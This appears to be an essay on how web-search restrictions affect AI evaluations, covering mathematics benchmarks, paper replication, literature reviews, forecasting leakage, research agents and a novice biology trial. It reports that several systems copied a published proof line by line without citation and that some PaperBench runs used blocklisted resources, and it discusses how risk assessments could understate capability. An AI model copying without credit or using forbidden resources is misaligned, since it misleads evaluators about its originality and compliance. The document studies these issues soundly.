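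Joe Kileel's question extended a theorem he and two colleagues published in 2024. The best answer came from a run whose prompt prohibited web search. The answer was essentially correct, and its proof differed from his. Kileel thought that finding and understanding the 2024 paper would give a model a head start. The model may still have learned from that paper in training, but the different proof is some evidence that it did more than adapt the published one.

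Tammy Kolda asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations. The model's best solution was correct and needed less computation than her own because it used an idea she had missed, though she found it obvious in hindsight. She knew that language models often surface existing work, so she searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec", a description of the central step, and found the main idea in an earlier paper that the model had not cited. She could hardly have searched for that phrase before reading the solution, so a check for earlier work belongs after the run.

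Her question was still a fair test of whether a system can produce a useful method, and she planned to borrow from the answer. It didn't settle whether the model could have come up with the idea itself, because the idea was already in print.

### A proof translated from a published one

The organisers tried to remove such cases from the second batch in advance. Question writers ran their problems on several models, and the project dropped two problems as a result. One reduced at once to a published theorem, and the other followed quickly from a paper that a language model had found in a search. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, and 30 specialists refereed the 39 solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7 of the 10 problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor repairs. The best single system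 got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. In 2025 he had published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. For First Proof he changed the setting so that no system could apply his theorem directly. He wrote before the test that, to succeed, a system would have to either invent its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate the argument. He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to manage this fairly quickly. Someone who didn't know the paper might need years, and the original problem had taken him about four.

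Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Several solutions followed his wording line by line, using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels (B, T, D and H), without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a human who submitted such a paper would be accused of plagiarism.

Because Schwartz had registered his expectations, the result is easy to interpret. The systems showed that they could adapt a difficult published argument to a new setting, which is a real research skill. They did not show that they could have solved the problem without his paper, which by his estimate would have been a far greater achievement. Banning search would not have settled whether they could, since the models might have learned the paper in training. Keeping a problem's answer unpublished prevents systems from copying it, but they may still be able to adapt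 a published proof of a closely related result.

Referees were to give a comprehensible and correct solution no worse than "minor revisions", however bad its citations. This is reasonable for a test of whether systems can produce correct proofs, but it means that the total of seven problems mixes translated arguments with original ones. Readers can tell them apart because Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' reports and marked whether a solution needed revision for its mathematics or only for its citations. The referees found missing or wrong citations in more than half of the solutions.

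The strongest evidence of derivation came from Problem 5, about an equation with a random term. One system solved it with an approach that impressed the referees and differed from the authors' unpublished solution, so the result is hard to explain by web search or memory. The referees still wanted more references in all four systems' attempts at the problem.

### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof's problems have known solutions of at most eight pages, which limits how hard they can be. Adamczewski and Bloom instead chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked them for their interest and apparent difficulty, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A system has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, within a budget of $300.

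A Lean proof can establish that an answer is correct, but not that it is new. A system's proof would pass the checker even if a forgotten paper had already settled the conjecture. The main protection against this is Bloom's selection of conjectures. Mathematicians have given most of the 68 a great deal of attention for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than it was among DeepMind's 700.

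Of the five models in the first round, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, and further attempts with larger budgets brought its total to five. These include problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra proved or disproved some of the conjectures several times. Bloom's first impression is that its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. This variety fits with derivation, since a model reproducing a memorized proof would be more likely to give the same argument each time. Bloom warns, however, that deciding whether two proofs are really different will take longer.

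The models had no internet access, but they could consult a fixed collection of 476,000 papers in pure mathematics that ends in 2022. This is close to the right condition for testing a claim of new mathematics, because the models could look up existing work but not anyone's later solution. The collection may not have helped much, since it made no difference to accuracy when researchers tested it on another set of open conjectures. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives models a web search tool for its other set of unsolved problems, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026). Both approaches are fair while the problems remain unsolved.

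That condition is already ceasing to hold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions appeared in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. A model with web access could now look those solutions up, so the network block, which mattered little in August, has become necessary.

A model that solves one of the 17 problems today is no longer producing a new result. Its success is still good evidence of derivation if its training ended before the solution appeared, as it did for every model that Epoch AI had evaluated by the end of October. Once later models have the solutions in their training data, Epoch AI can leave those problems out and compare all models on the rest. It also plans to use failures as evidence, because a later model that can't solve a problem an earlier one solved,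 even with the answer in its training data, is probably weaker at mathematics.

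## Research tasks that a search ban would misjudge

A model that works on an unsolved mathematics problem without the internet loses some background reading, but the problem stays the same. For other tasks, reading is much of the work. A model can't review papers it can't read, and a forecaster who hasn't seen the news doesn't know how things stand on the day of the forecast. A search ban in such a test would fail systems that can do the job. The evaluator still has to keep the answer out of reach, so the test needs a restriction that blocks the answer but leaves nearly all other material available.

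| Task | What the claim includes | What a search ban would get wrong | Narrower restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating a paper | Documentation, datasets and related work | Fails agents that can write the code but can't get the data it runs on | Block the authors' code and other replications |
| Writing a literature review | Finding sources as well as summarising them | Fails systems for not citing what they couldn't look up | Hide the published review and anything later; leave its sources open |
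| Forecasting | News up to the day of the question | Fails forecasters for not knowing the current situation | Allow only material from before that day |
| Open-ended research | Everything already published | Fails agents for missing earlier work and existing data | Use questions with unpublished answers and leave search open |
| Helping a novice | A novice who already has the internet | Credits the model with help the web would have given anyway | Give both groups the internet and only one group the model |

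### Replicating a paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and asked them to write all the code for the experiments from scratch. A fresh machine then ran the code, and a language model graded the result against 8,316 criteria that the researchers had developed with the papers' authors. The criteria cover whether the right code exists, whether it runs, and whether its results match the paper's.

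In Starace and colleagues' benchmark, agents could browse the web and download software, but they could not use anything on a blocklist drawn up for each paper, which contained the paper's original code and any other replication online. Starace and colleagues wanted to measure whether an agent can build complex experiments itself, and an earlier benchmark already tested whether agents can work with existing research code. They also ask developers to give agents the access keys needed to download datasets, because getting an account is an ancillary skill, one that the task requires but that they don't mean to assess.

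If the evaluators had banned all retrieval, an agent could still have written plausible code, but it could not have run experiments that required downloading a dataset. It would have lost the marks awarded for running the code and matching the results, and a reader could easily have attributed the low score to poor programming.

To enforce the blocklist, a program searched the logs for listed addresses and people reviewed the matches. The reviewers found that 10 of 646 runs (1.5%) had used a blocked resource, and scored those runs zero. The program can't recognise a copy of the code at an unlisted address. But a copy helps less in PaperBench than in a bug-fixing test, because the authors' code is often incomplete or faulty and lacks the script that PaperBench requires.

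For the human comparison, eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning attempted four of the papers under the same rule, using any website or AI assistant not on the blocklist. On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Across all 20 papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in the main experiment, at 21.0%. These scores date from April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

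A blocklist can't stop a newer model from using code it memorized in training. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, checked for memorization by removing the agents' ability to run code and making them guess the answer to every task. Memorization rates were below 9%, although the evaluators caution that this is not a strict upper limit.

### Writing a literature review

Many scientific papers have a related work section, which explains what others have already done. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave AI systems the abstracts of 63 computer science papers posted between April and June 2025 and asked them to write this section for each paper. Each paper's original section serves as the model answer.

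The systems could search only arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and a filter removed anything published after the paper in question. The filter keeps out later papers that discuss the same earlier work, but it might not remove the paper itself, so an evaluator who uses this design should also block that paper by name. The paper's sources should stay available, because a literature review requires finding them, even though finding them can spoil a test of reasoning.

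Five of the benchmark's seven measures grade the sources on whether they are relevant, include the important works, are widely cited, and support the claims attached to them. A system without search would have to cite from memory, so it would do badly on recent work even if it could judge and combine papers well when given them.

Even with search, no system scored above 31% on the average of all seven measures. OpenAI's Deep Research, which came first, cited 19% of the references that a language model had labelled important and included 39% of the essential facts in the human-written sections. A larger edition from November 2025, with 200 papers from a wider range of subjects, supported the same main conclusions.

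Patel and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty lay in finding sources. When they gave one version of their own system the important references, the share of essential facts it included rose from 31% to 53%. Finding sources was therefore a large part of the problem, but the system still left out nearly half of the facts even with the right papers. Its combined score rose more, from 29% to 78%, partly because a system that receives the references automatically gets full marks for having them.

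### Forecasting

The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. This can take months or years, so researchers often use questions whose outcomes they already know and try to show the system only what was available when each question opened. A search ban would force the system to rely on its training data, so a poor forecast could reflect old information rather than poor judgement. A date limit on search is the natural restriction, but it is hard to enforce.

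Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain how date-limited searches can return later information. Website owners update pages without changing the publication date, old articles carry sidebars with new headlines, and search engines can't always determine when a page first appeared. In one example, a search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October.

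The order of search results can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, the results included an article about how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened in Washington on 6 January 2021. Such an article may really predate the cutoff, so checking its date or text would not detect the leak.

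In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date limits fail, using 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the limit to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question from Google and, for 389 of the questions, from DuckDuckGo. A language model then graded each page for information from after that day.

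| What got past the date limit | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong hint or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The rates for questions are high partly because each covers about 100 pages, far more than many agents would open. Older date limits leaked more because the pages had more time to be updated. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

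To see how leaks affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages and compared its Brier scores:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
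|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages that gave a strong hint or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that revealed the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a probability of about 51% would score 0.244, and one who always gave it about 67% would score 0.108. This comparison used 93 questions chosen because at least one page revealed the answer, so leaks would probably improve the average score across all questions by less. The same model graded the leaks and made the forecasts, and it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

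One result in the table counts against the case for allowing search. Pages without later information did not help the model, so a search ban would hardly have hurt its performance on these questions. The model may have been poor at using old news, or removing every page with later information may also have removed the most useful pages. For instance, a regularly updated page on missile tests would have been a good source even before the updates. The result is a reason to test whether news helps a particular system, but a claim about forecasting with access to news still requires a test that provides that access.

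Even with a perfect date limit, a system could copy the probabilities that people published on prediction sites before an event. Copying them is acceptable if the claim is that the system makes useful forecasts, but the evaluator should block those sites as well if the claim is that the system equals human forecasters by its own judgement.

The choice of questions can give answers away too. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A system that knows the date and that the question has been settled can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of one set of forecasting questions and 10% of another, and restricting search cannot fix it.

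### Open-ended research

If nobody has published the answer, the evaluator can let the agent search the whole web. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, the other about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent received one central question from each paper, with no hints about promising approaches, and had to write its own paper. Members of the original teams then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

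The evaluation tests whether an agent can carry out a research project, so the agents could use published work and public datasets. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, extra computing power for experiments, and unrestricted web access. If search had been banned, an agent could have reinvented a known method without being able to find out, and the graders would have marked its paper down for lack of originality.

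Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and their literature reviews impressed the graders. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

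These failures are easier to interpret because search was open and the agents could look up almost anything the human researchers could. The agents' papers had 16 and 36 references, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals, and a search ban cannot explain the difference.

There were only five runs: two pilots, the two graded runs, and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Two clear rejections are good evidence about these agents on these questions, but weak evidence about AI research in general. One of the two papers is already public, so a later agent could look up its findings.

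### Judging how much a model helps a novice

Some evaluations ask what a model adds to what a person could already do. For a novice with an internet connection, the claim is about a difference:

effect of the model = success with the internet and the model − success with the internet alone

If neither group had the internet, the model would get credit for explaining things that people could have learned from a video or an online manual. A search ban would then make the model look more helpful than it is, which is the opposite of its effect on the other four tasks.

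*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that made the right comparison. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks without human guidance. All of them could use ordinary online resources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 were the comparison group. The assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

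The comparison group needed access to the internet without language models, so the researchers blocked the models both on the laptops they supplied and on the network. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get help from outside. Four people in the comparison group still reported occasional use of AI tools, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

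Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Without internet access, the comparison group would have lost YouTube, and the trial would have measured the models against an unrealistically weak alternative.

Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed three core tasks, which was the main outcome. With so few successes, the result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The models date from mid-2025, but the same design would work with newer ones.

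### Two systems that swap places

A search ban can also change which of two systems looks better. In a hypothetical example, systems A and B each attempt 100 tasks. Forty test reasoning and supply all the information needed, while the other sixty depend on a source that neither system is likely to remember. The evaluator runs the test once with search banned and once with search allowed but the answer key blocked.

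| Tasks solved | A, search banned | B, search banned | A, search open | B, search open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reasoning tasks | 36 | 24 | 36 | 26 |
| 60 tasks that need a source | 12 | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| Total | 48 | 30 | 60 | 74 |

A leads by 18 points when search is banned, which supports the claim that A does more without outside information. A is therefore the better choice for a computer with no internet connection. B leads by 14 points when search is allowed, which supports the claim that B is better at this mix of work with web access. B's lead does not show that it reasons better, since A is well ahead on the reasoning tasks in both conditions.

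The total score also depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains. If the test had 80 reasoning tasks and 20 that need a source, the same success rates with search open would give A 80 points and B 68, and the two systems would not swap places. The evaluator should therefore report scores for the two kinds of task separately.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any system that scores 70 or more. Both systems score well below that when search is banned, but B reaches it when search is allowed.

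### Browsing in developers' risk assessments

AI companies have frameworks that tie their precautions to a model's abilities, and some of the benchmarks used to judge those abilities involve research. Starace and colleagues suggest PaperBench as a measure in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because a model that can reproduce AI research may also be able to speed it up. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists a ten-paper version of PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement.

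A company that places a model below a danger threshold is claiming that the model can't do something, so the test should allow everything the model will have when deployed. If a company ran PaperBench with retrieval banned and then released the model with web access, a low score could reflect missing datasets and documentation, which would make the model look safer than it is.

The version of the model also matters. OpenAI ran its risk evaluations on the deep research model itself, a version of o3 optimised for web browsing, before releasing it (*Deep Research System Card*, 2025). Results for a model without that training would have been weaker evidence about the product.

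Search can sometimes lower a score, and changes to other settings can also help one model and hurt another. When Starace and colleagues stopped agents from ending PaperBench tasks early and gave them new instructions, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. For a risk assessment, it is therefore safer to test with and without search, check the logs for copied answers, and then base the judgement on the higher score. If copying explains the higher score, the assessor has to ask whether someone misusing the model could copy the same material.

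### Leaks, repeatability and fixed collections

Defenders of search bans could reply that narrower restrictions don't work well enough. Date limits let the answer through on roughly half of the forecasting questions, and PaperBench's monitor detects only the addresses on its list. The live web also changes, so nobody can repeat a test under exactly the same conditions. A ban is easy to enforce, and the restriction stays the same from year to year.

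Banning search on these tasks prevents the test from measuring the claimed capability, and repeating the test would only reproduce that error. A fixed document collection, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, is better than a ban because it makes the test repeatable and still gives the system something to search.

For forecasting, El Lahib and colleagues recommend using collections of pages saved before the outcome was known. Saved copies exclude later edits and new sidebars, and their dates are reliable, although the researchers did not test how well this approach works in practice. The ranking of results can still reveal the future. One forecasting test they describe retrieves only saved pages but orders them by Google's current ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest older search methods or simple word matching, and accept that these may find much worse pages.

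DeepScholar-Bench, which tests literature reviews, limits search to arXiv. This makes systems easier to compare, but arXiv has only a little over 63% of the works that the human authors cited, so even a perfect search would miss many of them. The search tool also matters, since the same system's combined score was 26%, 29% or 33% depending on which of three search services it used. The score therefore describes a system with a particular tool and collection, and may be a poor guide to how the system would do on the open web.

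A fixed collection suits literature reviews and past forecasts, because the evaluator can work out in advance roughly which sources a good answer needs. For replication, the collection would also have to include the software and datasets an agent might reasonably choose. It suits open-ended research least, because nobody knows where the project will lead, and a collection built around the expected approach would penalise an agent that tried a different one.

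In a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, a changing web does little harm to the comparison because both groups use it during the same weeks. Evaluators who compare AI systems on the live web can get some of this protection by running the systems at the same time. They can also rank the systems on a fixed collection first, then run a smaller sample on the live web to see whether the ranking holds. If they save every page the agents open, other researchers can check what each answer relied on, even though they can't repeat the search.
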